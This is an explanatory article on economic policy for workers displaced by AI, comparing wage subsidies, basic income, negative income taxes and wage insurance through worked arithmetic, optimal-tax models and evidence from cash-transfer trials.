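# Wage subsidies and basic income as support for workers displaced by AI

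## What is a wage subsidy, and how does it differ from a basic income?

A wage subsidy is public money that raises the pay of low-wage workers and goes only to people who have a job. Economists took it up in the 1930s as a remedy for mass unemployment and again in the 1990s as a remedy for low pay. Some now suggest it for workers who lose their jobs to artificial intelligence. The main alternative for these workers is an unconditional basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every individual, whether or not they work and whatever their income.

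A wage subsidy tops up a worker's pay, while a basic income gives everyone the same amount, employed or not. If an AI system takes over the work of a bookkeeper who earns $30 an hour, and the best job the bookkeeper can then find pays $12, a wage subsidy would add to the $12 for as long as the bookkeeper stays in that job. Most rich countries currently instead pay a benefit to people without work and withdraw it as they earn. A wage subsidy supports the bookkeeper without paying anyone to stay out of work, which is what critics usually say a basic income does. But it does nothing for a person who cannot find even the $12 job.

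American proposals from 2026 span these options. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reported on a bill that Senate Democrats introduced in October. It would keep the conventional system but let benefits last up to 52 weeks, rather than the present standard of up to 26, once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%. *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, combines several policies in sequence. According to the summary in Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, wage insurance (a temporary top-up for people who take a pay cut) would come early, wider unemployment insurance would follow if joblessness reached recession levels, and UBI-style payments would come only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels.

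### Two properties that separate the policies

Two questions help distinguish a wage subsidy from a basic income. Must a person have a job to receive the payment, and is the payment enough to live on by itself?

| Policy | Must the recipient have a job? | Is the payment alone enough to live on? |
|---|---|---|
| Wage subsidy | Yes | No |
| Full basic income | No | Yes |
| Partial basic income | No | No |
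| Negative income tax | No | Depends on the size of the guarantee |
| Tax-and-benefit system | No; the benefit goes mainly to people without work | In principle, at a minimum standard |

Some advocates of basic income want less than the full version. *Problems with Wage Subsidies* (2024), for example, argues against wage subsidies and for a small basic income that every citizen receives as of right.

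Under a negative income tax, the state pays people on low incomes instead of taxing them. If it guarantees $10,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned, a person with no earnings receives the full $10,000, a person who earns $12,000 receives $4,000, and the payment reaches zero at earnings of $20,000. A $10,000 basic income with a 50% tax on all earnings gives the same result. The person who earns $12,000 keeps $6,000 after tax and receives the $10,000, which makes $16,000 under either scheme. Van Parijs, a philosopher who favours basic income, concluded in *Philippe Van Parijs Replies* that a negative income tax is no cheaper in any economically relevant sense than a basic income with the same guarantee, and he attributed the apparent saving to "fiscal cosmetics".

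Someone with a job receives the same amount from a wage subsidy that pays every worker $100 a week as from a basic income that pays every person $100 a week. Leaving aside the taxes that fund them, the two schemes differ only for people without a job, who receive the basic income but not the subsidy. The basic income costs more because it covers these people, and supporters of the two schemes disagree mainly about whether it should.

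### Four kinds of support that depend on work

Workers receive an hourly wage subsidy with each pay cheque. The amount per hour depends only on the hourly wage, so someone who works more hours at the same wage receives more in total.

An annual tax credit, of which the main American example is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), depends on income over a whole year. *How to end low-wage work forever* (Glasner and Ozimek, 2025), a proposal from the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, criticizes the EITC for arriving once a year, after the worker has filed a tax return, and for giving childless adults very little. Above a certain annual income, the credit also shrinks with each additional dollar, even when it comes from working longer hours at the same low wage.

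An employer-side subsidy is a payment or tax cut to the employer that lowers the cost of hiring or keeping a worker. One example is the US Targeted Jobs Tax Credit, which ran from 1979 to 1994 and is examined in Lawrence Katz's *Wage Subsidies for the Disadvantaged*. In the textbook account, paying the employer has the same effect as paying the worker, because wages adjust until the gain is split the same way. Dickert-Conlin and Holtz-Eakin compared the two forms and still favoured paying workers directly, partly because low-wage workers are not always low-income workers, so a payment to firms is hard to target at those with low incomes.

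Wage insurance covers part of the gap between a displaced worker's old and new pay, for a limited time. It is the only one of the four that depends on what the person used to earn. An American programme for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the gap for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Under that formula, the bookkeeper would get $9 an hour on top of the $12, and would reach the limit after about 28 weeks of full-time work.

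### Where the idea came from

Arthur Cecil Pigou, a Cambridge economist, analysed wage subsidies in *The Theory of Unemployment* (1933), when unemployment in Britain was unprecedented. He started from the rule that an employer hires until the value of one more worker's output equals the wage, *w*. A subsidy of *s* per worker lowers the employer's cost to *w* − *s*, so it affects hiring as a wage cut of *s* would, but without reducing the worker's pay. Pigou concluded that the subsidised industry must demand more labour unless demand for its product is perfectly inelastic, meaning that customers would buy the same amount at any price.

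Pigou also saw that the public cost depends heavily on who qualifies. Let *A* be the number of people already working in the industry, *N* the number of new hires, *D* the number who lose jobs in competing industries as a result, and *b* the sum the state gains when one person moves from unemployment into work (the benefit it saves plus the contributions it collects). A subsidy on everyone's wages costs

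*s*(*A* + *N*) − *b*(*N* − *D*),

while a subsidy on new hires alone costs *sN* − *b*(*N* − *D*). With 1,000 existing workers, 100 new hires, 20 jobs lost elsewhere, a subsidy of $10 and a gain of $50 per person, the general subsidy costs $7,000 and the narrow one makes the state $3,000. Pigou thought the narrow one exceedingly difficult to run in practice. The term *D* matters too: if the state subsidises some coal mines, other coal mines will want fewer men.

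Pigou wrote in the preface that the book's aim was "to clarify thought, not to advocate a policy". *A Reassessment of Pigou's Theory of Unemployment* (Leeson and Schiffman, 2017) points out that he nonetheless used the theory to judge policies. It also finds in the book a quite different way to raise employment, by lowering social benefits and taxes on the wealthy.

Nicholas Kaldor published *Wage Subsidies as a Remedy for Unemployment* in 1936. Some thirty years later, as an adviser to the British Chancellor of the Exchequer, he proposed the Regional Employment Premium, a wage subsidy that the Labour government enacted in 1967. According to *Can economics be scientific?* (Wulwick, 1983), it aimed to reduce unemployment in the regions with the most unemployment and to increase net exports.

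Zamora Vargas, in *Welfare without the Welfare State*, traces Milton Friedman's negative income tax to the early 1940s and describes it as a floor under every citizen's income. By 1962, according to Moffitt (2003), Friedman wanted to rebuild all welfare programmes around it, so that support would fall only slowly as a poor person's income rose.

Edmund Phelps gave the wage subsidy its modern purpose. Glasner and Ozimek credit his 1994 proposal as the first, but Kaldor's came earlier. *Rewarding Work* (Phelps 2007, first published in 1997) starts from the gap that had opened since the 1970s between the pay of low-paid workers and that of the middle class. Many people at the bottom had left the labour force, and those who stayed had weaker ties to their jobs. Phelps wanted to give firms a tax credit for every low-wage worker they employed, so that firms would compete for these workers, raising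 their pay and hiring more of them. According to a hostile review from FEE, a free-market foundation, the subsidy would be $3 an hour for a worker whose labour is worth $4 an hour to the employer, falling to 6 cents for one whose labour is worth $12. *Problems with Wage Subsidies* objects that such a scheme misses the children of single parents who are too busy with childcare to take a job, and that it disciplines the poor into accepting low-wage work.

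In *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996), the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a compromise between the two, an income for people who work or take part in some other recognised activity. He wanted fewer people to depend on means-tested benefits, but expected voters to reject a citizen's income that required nothing in return.

Later American proposals again tied support to paid work. Oren Cass argued in the Manhattan Institute's *The Wage Subsidy* (2015) that a subsidy would reduce poverty and improve upward mobility more than a much higher minimum wage or a larger EITC would. The economist Scott Sumner, writing at Econlib in 2018, preferred subsidies for low wages to a UBI because there was "still plenty of useful work to do", but allowed that a UBI might make sense once robots did most of it. This is a large concession in the case of AI, because it makes the choice of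 policy depend on how much work remains.

### The Glasner and Ozimek schedule

Glasner and Ozimek want to reproduce the effects of full employment for people who have not benefited from ordinary economic growth. They count roughly 21 million American workers who earn less than $16 an hour and nearly 10 million men aged 25 to 54 who have no job.

- The target wage is 80% of the national median hourly wage. The median for hourly workers was $20 in 2024, so the target is $16.
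- The state pays the worker 80% of the gap between the employer's wage and the target.
- The employer must pay at least $7.25 an hour, the federal minimum wage.

When an employer pays a wage *w* between $7.25 and $16, the subsidy is 0.8 × ($16 − *w*), and the worker takes home $12.80 + 0.2*w*.

| Employer pays | State adds | Worker receives |
|---|---|---|
| $7.25 | $7.00 | $14.25 |
| $8.00 | $6.40 | $14.40 |
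| $12.00 | $3.20 | $15.20 |
| $15.00 | $0.80 | $15.80 |
| $16.00 | $0.00 | $16.00 |

John Karl Scholz had earlier designed a wage subsidy of this kind for The Hamilton Project. It would pay workers in certain depressed areas half the gap between their market wage and $11.30 an hour.

Glasner and Ozimek set the subsidy at 80% of the gap between a worker's wage and a $16 target so that raises still increase take-home pay. If the subsidy covered the whole gap, a restaurant worker earning $8 an hour would take home $16, and would still take home $16 after a raise to $11. At 80%, the same raise increases take-home pay from $14.40 to $15.00.

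The wage floor of $7.25 is meant to prevent fraud. Without one, an employer could hire someone at $0 for a job that does not exist, and the two could share a subsidy of $12.80 an hour. With the floor, the largest possible subsidy is $7.00, less than the wage the employer must pay, and Glasner and Ozimek conclude that fraud would no longer be profitable. This holds only if the kickback comes out of the subsidy alone. A worker in a fake job at $7.25 receives $14.25 an hour and could hand back $10, leaving the employer $2.75 ahead and the worker $4.25 ahead. The floor makes fraud harder and limits how much can be stolen, but somebody would still have to check that the jobs are real.

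Glasner and Ozimek regard large-scale displacement by AI as a risk, not a forecast. If it happened, they argue, the subsidy would grow automatically as more people took low-paid jobs, and policymakers could cover more workers by widening the range of wages that qualify. A bookkeeper whose pay fell from $30 to $17 an hour would get nothing under the current range, but would qualify if the target wage were raised to $24. However, the wage floor would then have to rise to about $10.67 to keep the wage above the largest subsidy, as their own test requires. Employers would not hire anyone whose work was worth less than that.

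### Four concepts behind the argument

Marginal productivity is the money value that one more hour of a person's work adds for an employer. If an extra hour of a bookkeeper's time brings a shop $12, the shop will pay at most $12 for it.

The reservation wage is the lowest total pay at which a person will accept a job. If the bookkeeper's reservation wage is $14, the $12 job stays unfilled. The subsidy raises the total pay to $15.20, so the bookkeeper takes the job.

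The participation tax rate is the share of a job's gross pay that a person loses to taxes and withdrawn benefits when they go from being out of work to taking that job. Suppose the bookkeeper receives $200 a week in benefits while unemployed, and the new job pays $480 a week before tax. If the benefit stops and the tax bill is $40 a week, the bookkeeper loses $240 of the $480, so the rate is 50%.

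The effective marginal tax rate applies the same idea to one extra dollar of earnings. In the restaurant example, a raise of $3 an hour adds only 60 cents an hour to take-home pay, so the rate is 80%. By Glasner and Ozimek's own figures, their subsidy increases this rate when a worker gets a raise, although they write that it does not. They are right about longer hours, since each extra hour at $8 still brings $14.40.

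The first two concepts determine when a subsidy can produce a job. Glasner and Ozimek explain that their subsidy draws more people into work at the wages employers already offer, and does not directly raise employers' demand for labour. It therefore helps where the binding constraint, meaning what keeps a person out of work, is that the pay is too low to accept. If an hour of someone's work is instead worth only $6 to any employer, a wage floor of $7.25 would mean losing $1.25 on every hour, so no employer offers the job and the state has no wage to top up.

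## How does each system change the reward for working?

Suppose the best job a displaced worker can get pays $8 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, or $16,000 before tax. The worker's financial gain from taking it depends on what the state pays a person without a job and what it takes from or adds to the $16,000.

### One job offer under three systems

In a simplified tax-and-benefit system, the state pays $15,000 a year to a person without work and cuts the payment by $1 for every $1 earned. A worker who earns $16,000 a year, at $8 an hour, loses the whole benefit and is only $1,000 better off for working, or 50 cents an hour. With a UBI of $15,000 and a 40% tax on all earnings, the same worker keeps the whole payment and gains $9,600 from working. The Glasner and Ozimek subsidy raises the wage from $8 to $14.40 an hour, or $28,800 a year. If people out of work still receive $15,000, taking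 the job raises the worker's income by $13,800.

| System | Income without the job | Income with the job | Gain from working | Participation tax rate | Kept from a $3 raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn benefit | $15,000 | $16,000 | $1,000 | 93.75% | $3.00 |
| Basic income, 40% tax | $15,000 | $24,600 | $9,600 | 40% | $1.80 |
| 80% subsidy, $15,000 benefit | $15,000 | $28,800 | $13,800 | 13.75% | $0.60 |
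| 80% subsidy, no benefit | $0 | $28,800 | $28,800 | −80% | $0.60 |

Philippe Choné and Guy Laroque's *Optimal Taxation in the Extensive Model* explains why the participation tax rate matters here. A person choosing between a full-time job and no job compares total income in the two cases, not the tax on the last dollar earned.

The rate in the last row is negative because the worker gains more than the employer pays. More than half of that gain comes from abolishing the benefit, which leaves people who are out of work with no income. Abolishing it adds $15,000 to the reward for working, while the subsidy adds $12,800. It would add the same $15,000 under the ordinary system. Comparing a basic income with a subsidy that has no benefit beside it therefore mixes the effect of the subsidy with the effect of abolishing the benefit.

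The subsidy looks less attractive for part-time work. A person who works 1,000 hours a year at $8 an hour takes home $14,400 with the subsidy, which is less than the benefit. If the state makes up the difference, the person gains nothing by working until about 1,042 hours a year, or 20 a week. Under the basic income, the same 1,000 hours add $4,800 to the person's income. Total income is higher under the subsidy only above about 1,563 hours a year, or 30 a week. But each hour past the first 1,042 adds $14.40 under the subsidy, compared with $4.80 under the basic income.

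A basic income raises the reward for working for anyone who now loses a benefit by taking a job, if it replaces that benefit. For this job, the reward rises from $1,000 to $9,600. Glasner and Ozimek write that a basic income does not even attempt to increase the returns to work, which is wrong for these people.

### What happens to a raise

If the employer raises the wage from $8 to $11 an hour, the order of the systems reverses. A worker on the ordinary system keeps all $3.00 of the raise, because the benefit has already run out and this simplified version has no income tax. A worker on the basic income keeps $1.80 after tax. A worker on the subsidy keeps 60 cents, because the state's contribution falls from $6.40 an hour to $4.00.

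The loss of the other $2.40 is an 80% effective marginal tax rate. Glasner and Ozimek deny that the subsidy imposes this rate, but the definition they take from the Congressional Budget Office counts reduced government benefits as well as taxes, so it covers a shrinking subsidy. They can still fairly claim that the subsidy has no cliff, meaning that a raise never lowers take-home pay.

The 80% loss also weakens the argument that employers will still reward good workers. To raise its best cook's take-home pay by $1 an hour, a restaurant has to pay $5 more. If the cook also owes a 10% tax on wages, the cook keeps only 10 cents of each extra dollar, and with a 20% tax the cook would keep nothing. A wage cut also hurts the worker much less than before, which affects who ends up with the money.

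For displaced workers, the subsidy's main drawback is probably that it reduces the reward for retraining. Someone whose wage has fallen to $8 an hour and who trains for a $16 job would ordinarily gain $16,000 a year, but would gain only $3,200 with the subsidy. A subsidy covering half the gap to $16 would raise that gain to $8,000, but it would pay only $4 an hour at a wage of $8, so it would do less to make the $8 job worth taking.

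Under the ordinary system, workers keep more of a raise only once the benefit has run out. Glasner and Ozimek cite a study of a hypothetical family in Washington, D.C., that would have gained nothing as its earnings rose from $11,000 to $65,000, because taxes and lost benefits absorbed the whole increase.

### The income effect and the taxes

Basic income might reduce work for two reasons, which its critics often conflate. The income effect is that people with more money can afford to work less, even if an hour of work pays the same as before. The substitution effect comes from a change in what an hour of work pays. The 40% tax cuts that pay from $8 to $4.80, so a worker gives up less money by taking an hour off.

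Lottery prizes isolate the income effect because they don't change the winner's wage. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) used tax records to compare American winners' earnings before and after they won. For every extra $100 of wealth, households earned about $2.30 less a year. The drop was $1.30 in the poorest quarter of households and $3.10 in the richest. When the economists spread the prizes over the years in which winners would use them, each extra dollar of unearned income in a year reduced household earnings that year by about 50 cents. Studies of lotteries in Sweden and the Netherlands found smaller effects.

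The 50-cent figure cannot simply be multiplied by the size of a national UBI, because lottery winners only become richer, while the recipients of a basic income, taken together, also pay for it. A person whose new tax bill exceeds the payment is poorer and has a reason to work more. The same objection applies to a passage in an earlier draft of the lottery study that the economist Greg Mankiw (2021) highlighted in *Income effects on labor supply*. It predicted that a UBI would have a large effect on earnings, even leaving aside the disincentive from the taxes that pay for it.

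For example, in a group of ten adults, one has no job, two earn $16,000 and seven earn $49,000. A 40% tax on all earnings raises $150,000, exactly enough to pay each adult $15,000. Each of the seven higher earners pays $19,600 in tax and gets $15,000 back, and so loses $4,600, while the two low-paid workers each gain $8,600. All nine workers keep only 60 cents of each extra dollar they earn.

The subsidy also needs taxes, which the table above left out. For the same ten people, two subsidies of $12,800 and one benefit of $15,000 cost $40,600. A flat tax on all earnings would have to be 10.8%, and the low-paid workers would then lose about 91 cents of each extra dollar from a raise. If the tax applied only to earnings above $32,000, where the subsidy ends for a full-time worker, the rate would have to be 34%. Each of the seven would pay $5,800, more than their net payment under the basic income,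 because the low-paid workers receive more. The subsidy needs much less tax revenue than the basic income, but it still creates high marginal rates, and the highest fall on raises for low-paid workers.

A subsidy has an income effect too. Someone working 2,000 hours at $8 could make the same $16,000 in 1,111 hours at a subsidized $14.40. The higher hourly pay encourages longer hours and the extra income encourages shorter ones, so theory alone does not show which effect is larger. A person without a job gets nothing from the subsidy until they start work, so for them it only encourages work.

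Whether a basic income reduces employment overall also depends on its size and on what it replaces. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (Luduvice, 2024) simulated replacing the US income security system with a basic income funded by a consumption tax. When total spending stayed the same, employment and output rose. When payments were $1,000 a month, the consumption tax had to rise a great deal, and employment and output fell. These are model results, but they fit the arithmetic above. A basic income removes the penalty on taking a job for people whose current benefits shrink as they earn more, while the tax that pays for it reduces the reward for working for everyone else.

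### A partial basic income with a top-up

A top-up for the unemployed removes most of the difference between a wage subsidy and a partial basic income. One system could pay a flat subsidy of $3 an hour, which gives a full-time worker $6,000 a year, and keep the $15,000 benefit for people who want work and cannot find it. The other could pay everyone a partial basic income of $6,000 and give the unemployed a $9,000 top-up. Under both, a full-time worker at $8 an hour has $22,000, and an unemployed person has $15,000 and gains $7,000 by taking that job.

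The two systems differ only for people who choose not to work, who get nothing from the subsidy and $6,000 from the partial basic income. This group includes people who stay at home to look after children, if the rules do not count that as work. Under either system, the state must still check whether people claiming the $9,000 top-up are really looking for a job.

The match is exact only if all workers work the same hours, because a half-time worker would get $3,000 from the subsidy but $6,000 from the partial basic income. The match also requires the subsidy to be smaller than the benefit. For a full-time worker, the Glasner and Ozimek schedule is equivalent to a payment of $25,600 with an 80% tax on earnings up to $32,000. Nobody proposes a partial basic income that large, and the unemployed would need a deduction from it instead of a top-up.

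### When should the state pay more to the low-paid than to the unemployed?

The economist Emmanuel Saez (2002), in *Optimal Income Transfer Programs*, worked out how the best policy depends on the way people respond to it. In the simplest version of the model, each person can either do the one job that matches their skill or not work at all, so all responses are on the extensive margin. Wages are fixed. The government's best schedule then satisfies, for every job *i*,

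(*Tᵢ* − *T₀*) / (*cᵢ* − *c₀*) = (1 − *gᵢ*) / *eᵢ*

- *Tᵢ* is the net tax paid by a worker in job *i*. It is negative if the worker receives more than they pay.
- *T₀* is the net tax paid by a person without work, so a $15,000 benefit makes it −$15,000.
- *cᵢ* and *c₀* are the incomes these two people have after taxes and benefits.
- *gᵢ* is the value the government places on one more dollar for a worker in job *i*, measured in dollars of public money.
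- *eᵢ* is the participation elasticity: the percentage of workers in job *i* who stop working when the gap *cᵢ* − *c₀* shrinks by 1%.

To derive the formula, suppose the government raises the tax on job *i* by $1. If *h* people hold the job, the government collects *h* dollars but counts the workers' loss as *gᵢh*, for a net gain of (1 − *gᵢ*)*h*. The increase also leads *eᵢh* / (*cᵢ* − *c₀*) workers to quit. Each one costs the government *Tᵢ* − *T₀*, the tax it no longer collects plus the benefit it now pays. The quitters lose almost nothing, since they were undecided between working and not working. If the tax schedule is the best one, the net gain must equal the total cost of the workers quitting.

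When *gᵢ* is above 1, the right-hand side is negative, and the state should pay the low-paid worker more than it pays a person without work. If a dollar for a worker earning $16,000 is worth $1.20 and the elasticity is 0.5, the right-hand side is −0.4. The state should then pay the worker $10,667 more than it pays the person without work, so taking the job raises a person's income by $26,667.

Saez explains why it can be best to pay low-paid workers more than the unemployed, even though the workers are better off. The explanation starts from a system that pays the unemployed more. Giving low-paid workers an extra dollar costs the government a dollar, but the government values it at more than a dollar (*gᵢ* is above 1). It also persuades some unemployed people to take jobs, which saves the government money because it pays them less once they work. This holds even if the government cares most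 about the unemployed. It fails if the government cares so much about the worst-off that *gᵢ* is below 1 even for the lowest-paid workers, and the best policy is then a negative income tax.

The formula can also be reversed to find the value of *gᵢ* that would justify each system in the table. At an elasticity of 0.5, that value is 0.67 for the basic income, 0.92 for the subsidy with a benefit and 1.22 for the subsidy without one. For the withdrawn benefit it is −6.5, meaning that the government would have to want low-paid workers to be poorer. Saez notes that a negative value marks a tax schedule as inefficient. The subsidy with a benefit still pays the $8 worker less ($12,800) than the person without work ($15,000). A government that puts *gᵢ* above 1 would have to increase the subsidy or reduce the benefit.

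The result changes when people respond on the intensive margin, by working less hard or moving to an easier job. Higher pay for the lowest job now also attracts people from the job above it, who would earn less and pay less tax. In the version of the model with only this response, the rule for the lowest-paid job is

(*T₁* − *T₀*) / (*c₁* − *c₀*) = (*g₀* − 1)*h₀* / (*zh₁*)

Here *h₀* and *h₁* are the shares of people without work and in the lowest-paid job, *g₀* is the value of a dollar to a person without work, and *z* measures how readily people without work take the lowest-paid job as its relative reward rises. The left-hand side is negative only if *g₀* is below 1, so the state should subsidise the job only if it thinks a dollar does less good for the unemployed than for the average person. Most governments that want to redistribute would think it does at least as much good, so they should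 choose a negative income tax with a high rate of withdrawal.

People respond in both ways, so Saez simulated both together, using American earnings from 1996. The table gives his results for moderate intensive responses (an elasticity of 0.25) and a government that favors redistribution fairly strongly.

| Participation elasticity below $20,000 | Guaranteed income | Average marginal tax rate, $0 to $6,000 | Average marginal tax rate, $6,000 to $15,000 |
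|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9,900 | 83% | 67% |
| 0.5 | $7,300 | 37% | 60% |
| 1 | $4,500 | −8% | 51% |

Low-paid work receives a subsidy only in the last row. Saez considered 0.5 the most plausible value, and concluded that a sizeable guaranteed income, with no tax on roughly the first $5,000 of earnings, might be best. This is quite different from a wage subsidy without a benefit. The simulations leave out income effects. When Saez added them to the simpler model, they barely changed the best schedule but could substantially change the number of people out of work.

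Taxes in Saez's model depend on annual earnings, so they are the same for a person who works 2,000 hours at $8 an hour and one who works 500 hours at $32. An hourly subsidy can differ between the two if employers report hours honestly. It can therefore reward longer hours while providing less support as the wage rises, a combination Saez did not consider.

*Welfare Reform in European Countries*, by Immervoll, Kleven and colleagues, examined a similar choice in 15 European Union countries. It simulated the same increase in marginal tax rates on earnings, with the revenue shared equally either among everybody or among workers only. It found that paying everybody was undesirable in most countries unless the government had extreme redistributive tastes, while paying workers was desirable in a very wide range of cases. The main reason was that these countries already had large benefits, which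 they withdrew at high rates as earnings rose. The finding therefore applies to payments added to existing benefits, and less to a basic income that replaces them.

### What changes when jobs are hard to find

In Saez's model, everyone who looks for a job finds one, and a subsidy cannot affect what employers pay. Kroft, Kucko and colleagues (2020) added unemployment and let wages respond to the subsidy, which moved the best policy back towards a negative income tax.

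Their discussion paper, Lehmann, Kroft and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Income Taxation with Unemployment and Wage Responses*, which lists the same four economists in a different order, gives the reasoning. A subsidy may bring down the wage that employers pay, so workers keep less of it. It may also lead employers to create more jobs, which makes looking for work more worthwhile. Either way, the number of people who enter the labour market reveals how much the policy has really helped them. Let *r* be the increase in participation once wages and job openings have adjusted, divided by the increase there would be if they had stayed the same. In the simplest case, Saez's formula becomes

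(*Tᵢ* − *T₀*) / (*cᵢ* − *c₀*) = (1 − *rgᵢ*) / *Eᵢ*

where *Eᵢ* is the elasticity of actual employment after those adjustments. A subsidy larger than the unemployment benefit is now right only if *gᵢ* exceeds 1/*r*.

To estimate *r*, they studied single Americans without a bachelor's degree. They compared parents with childless people in the same state, whom changes to the Earned Income Tax Credit affected differently, to measure the response with the labour market held constant. They compared states over time to measure the response after wages and jobs had adjusted. Their simulations used a ratio of about 0.9, which means a subsidy is justified only if a dollar for a low-paid worker is worth more than about $1.11. At a value of $1.10, a subsidy would be justified under Saez's formula but not under theirs.

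The change affects the size of the benefit, even though it looks small. The simulated benefit for people without work was $6,500 a year using Saez's formula and the employment response measured within states. It rose to $7,100 with the smaller response measured between states, and to $8,300 with *r* included as well.

The case for supporting people without work was stronger in weak labour markets, where the simulated benefit was $10,500, compared with about $5,700 in strong ones. Under Saez's formula, the same change in employment responses moved the benefit by only about $500. Labour market conditions matter for workers displaced by AI because they may well be looking for jobs at the same time as many others.

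The estimates are imprecise, however, especially those that rely on differences between states, and the best policy depends heavily on them. Lehmann and colleagues found that the best benefit was $9,700 if *r* was 0.75. If *r* was 1.25, the best policy was a benefit of only $3,200 and a substantial subsidy for low-paid work.

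## How much less do people work when given unconditional cash?

In the most detailed American trial, people who received $1,000 a month for three years worked about 5% fewer hours than people who received $50 a month. Other trials found anything from no effect to a 20% cut in married women's hours. All of these trials were temporary, and none included the taxes that a national basic income would need. Economists who modelled a permanent scheme with those taxes predict a much larger fall in work.

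### Payments that shrink as people earn

The US government ran the first large trials, which tested a negative income tax. Moffitt (1981), in *The negative income tax*, lists four: New Jersey and Pennsylvania (1968–1972), rural parts of Iowa and North Carolina (1970–1972), Gary, Indiana (1971–1974), and Seattle and Denver (1970–1978). According to *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024), the New Jersey experiment enrolled 1,216 two-parent families with incomes below 150% of the poverty line. It guaranteed them an income of between 50% and 125% of the poverty line and reduced the payment by 30 to 70 cents for each dollar they earned.

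GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that husbands worked about 2 hours a week less (6%), wives 2.5 hours less (20%) and women who headed a household 2.8 hours less (15%). The reductions in hours are similar, and the percentages are larger for women mainly because they worked fewer hours to begin with.

These schemes gave low-paid workers more money and reduced how much they gained from each extra hour of work, as a basic income funded by an income tax would. Most later trials only handed out cash, so they resemble such a policy less closely in this respect.

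The data have serious weaknesses, especially in Seattle and Denver. A family that loses 50 cents of its payment for each dollar it earns can gain $20 by hiding $40 of earnings. Families in the comparison group had no such reason to hide earnings, so part of the recorded fall in work may never have happened. Greenberg and Halsey (1983) studied this problem in the Seattle-Denver data in *Systematic Misreporting and Effects of Income Maintenance Experiments on Work Effort*. Early results from Seattle and Denver also showed a 44% rise in family break-ups, but later analysis found no consistent support for a large increase, according to *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, a volume from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston.

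Riddell and Riddell (2021), in *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax*, reexamined the results for single parents and found that random assignment had failed in Gary and Seattle. In Denver and in a similar Canadian experiment in Manitoba, people who had been on welfare before the trial worked more once they had the negative income tax, as one would expect if each extra dollar earned reduced the new payment by less than it had reduced their welfare.

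### Keeping the benefit after finding a job

Finland tested a different change in 2017 and 2018. The government picked 2,000 people at random from those on the minimum unemployment benefit and replaced the benefit with a basic income of €560 a month, roughly the same amount after tax. They kept the €560 if they found a job, and they no longer had to look for one. Nobody could opt out, so the results do not depend on who volunteered.

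For a job paying €2,000 a month, the change cut the participation tax rate from about 66% to 43%. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, compared the 2,000 people receiving the basic income with other people on the same benefits, who worked an average of 49 days in the first year. The basic income group worked 1.5 days more that year (95% confidence interval: 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more) and 6.6 days more in the second year (1.3 to 11.9). However, a reform at the start of 2018 tightened the rules for unemployment benefits and affected the two groups differently, so nobody can tell how much of the second-year gain came from the basic income.

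The Finnish trial tells us little about whether extra money makes people work less, because recipients got no extra money while unemployed. But it does test the claim that people stay unemployed because work doesn't pay. Taking a job became much more financially rewarding, yet recipients worked at most a few extra days. Verho and colleagues suggest that many recipients lacked the skills employers wanted. A third had only a basic education, and long-term unemployment was common. A wage subsidy also works by making a job pay better, so it might do little for people who lack these skills.

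### Cash on top of existing income

The $1,000-a-month trial comes closer to isolating the effect of extra money. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Illinois and Texas, with an average household income of about $29,900. From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profits paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and $50 a month to the other 2,000. About 96% of participants were still answering the main survey near the end.

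The estimates below come from the September 2025 revision, and the ranges follow from its standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect of the larger payment | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants employed | −3.9 points | −7.2 to −0.6 |
| Participant's weekly hours | −1.4 | −2.6 to −0.2 |
| Weekly hours of participant and partner together | −2.4 | −4.0 to −0.8 |
| Participant's annual wages and salary | −$1,600 | −$3,400 to +$200 |

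The estimated effect on employment depends on the data source. In the surveys, the share employed fell by 2.2 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In records that employers file with the state, it fell by 6.6 points. The 3.9-point estimate in the table combines the two sources. Employer records leave out gig work and most self-employment, but the surveys showed no shift into those kinds of work. With only surveys, researchers would probably have reported no clear effect on employment, and most American pilots use only surveys.

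For each extra dollar of cash, participants' own income from other sources fell by about 16 cents and their household's by about 29 cents. The household figure is smaller than the 50 cents that Golosov and colleagues estimated for American lottery winners. Daruich and Fernández (2022) report in *Universal Basic Income* that lottery winners' annual earnings in a large Swedish study fell by $1.31 for every $100 they won, compared with about $2.30 in the United States, and that the fall stayed about the same for ten years.

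A German trial paid more relative to many recipients' incomes and found no effect on employment. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021 with 1,580 who did not. All were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone, and none were unemployed at the start. The cash raised recipients' household incomes by 46% to 110%. Recipients reported working about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and about 3% moved to part-time work, an effect that was not statistically significant.

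DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* page lists the first German results under a title that translates as "no withdrawal from the labour market, but better mental health". The German estimates are compatible with the American ones despite that title. Weekly hours fell by almost the same amount, 1.3 in Germany and 1.4 in the United States. With only 107 recipients, the German researchers could rule out only employment effects larger than 5 percentage points in either direction, and the American fall in employment of 3.9 points lies within that range.

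Most American pilots are also too small, and lose too many participants, to measure the effect on work precisely. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute working paper, covers 30 randomised pilots that published employment results. On average, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points, but individual results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20. Half the pilots paid 151 people or fewer, and on average 37% of participants dropped out. With that dropout rate, a pilot with 151 recipients and a comparison group of 175 could easily be wrong by 14 points in either direction through chance alone.

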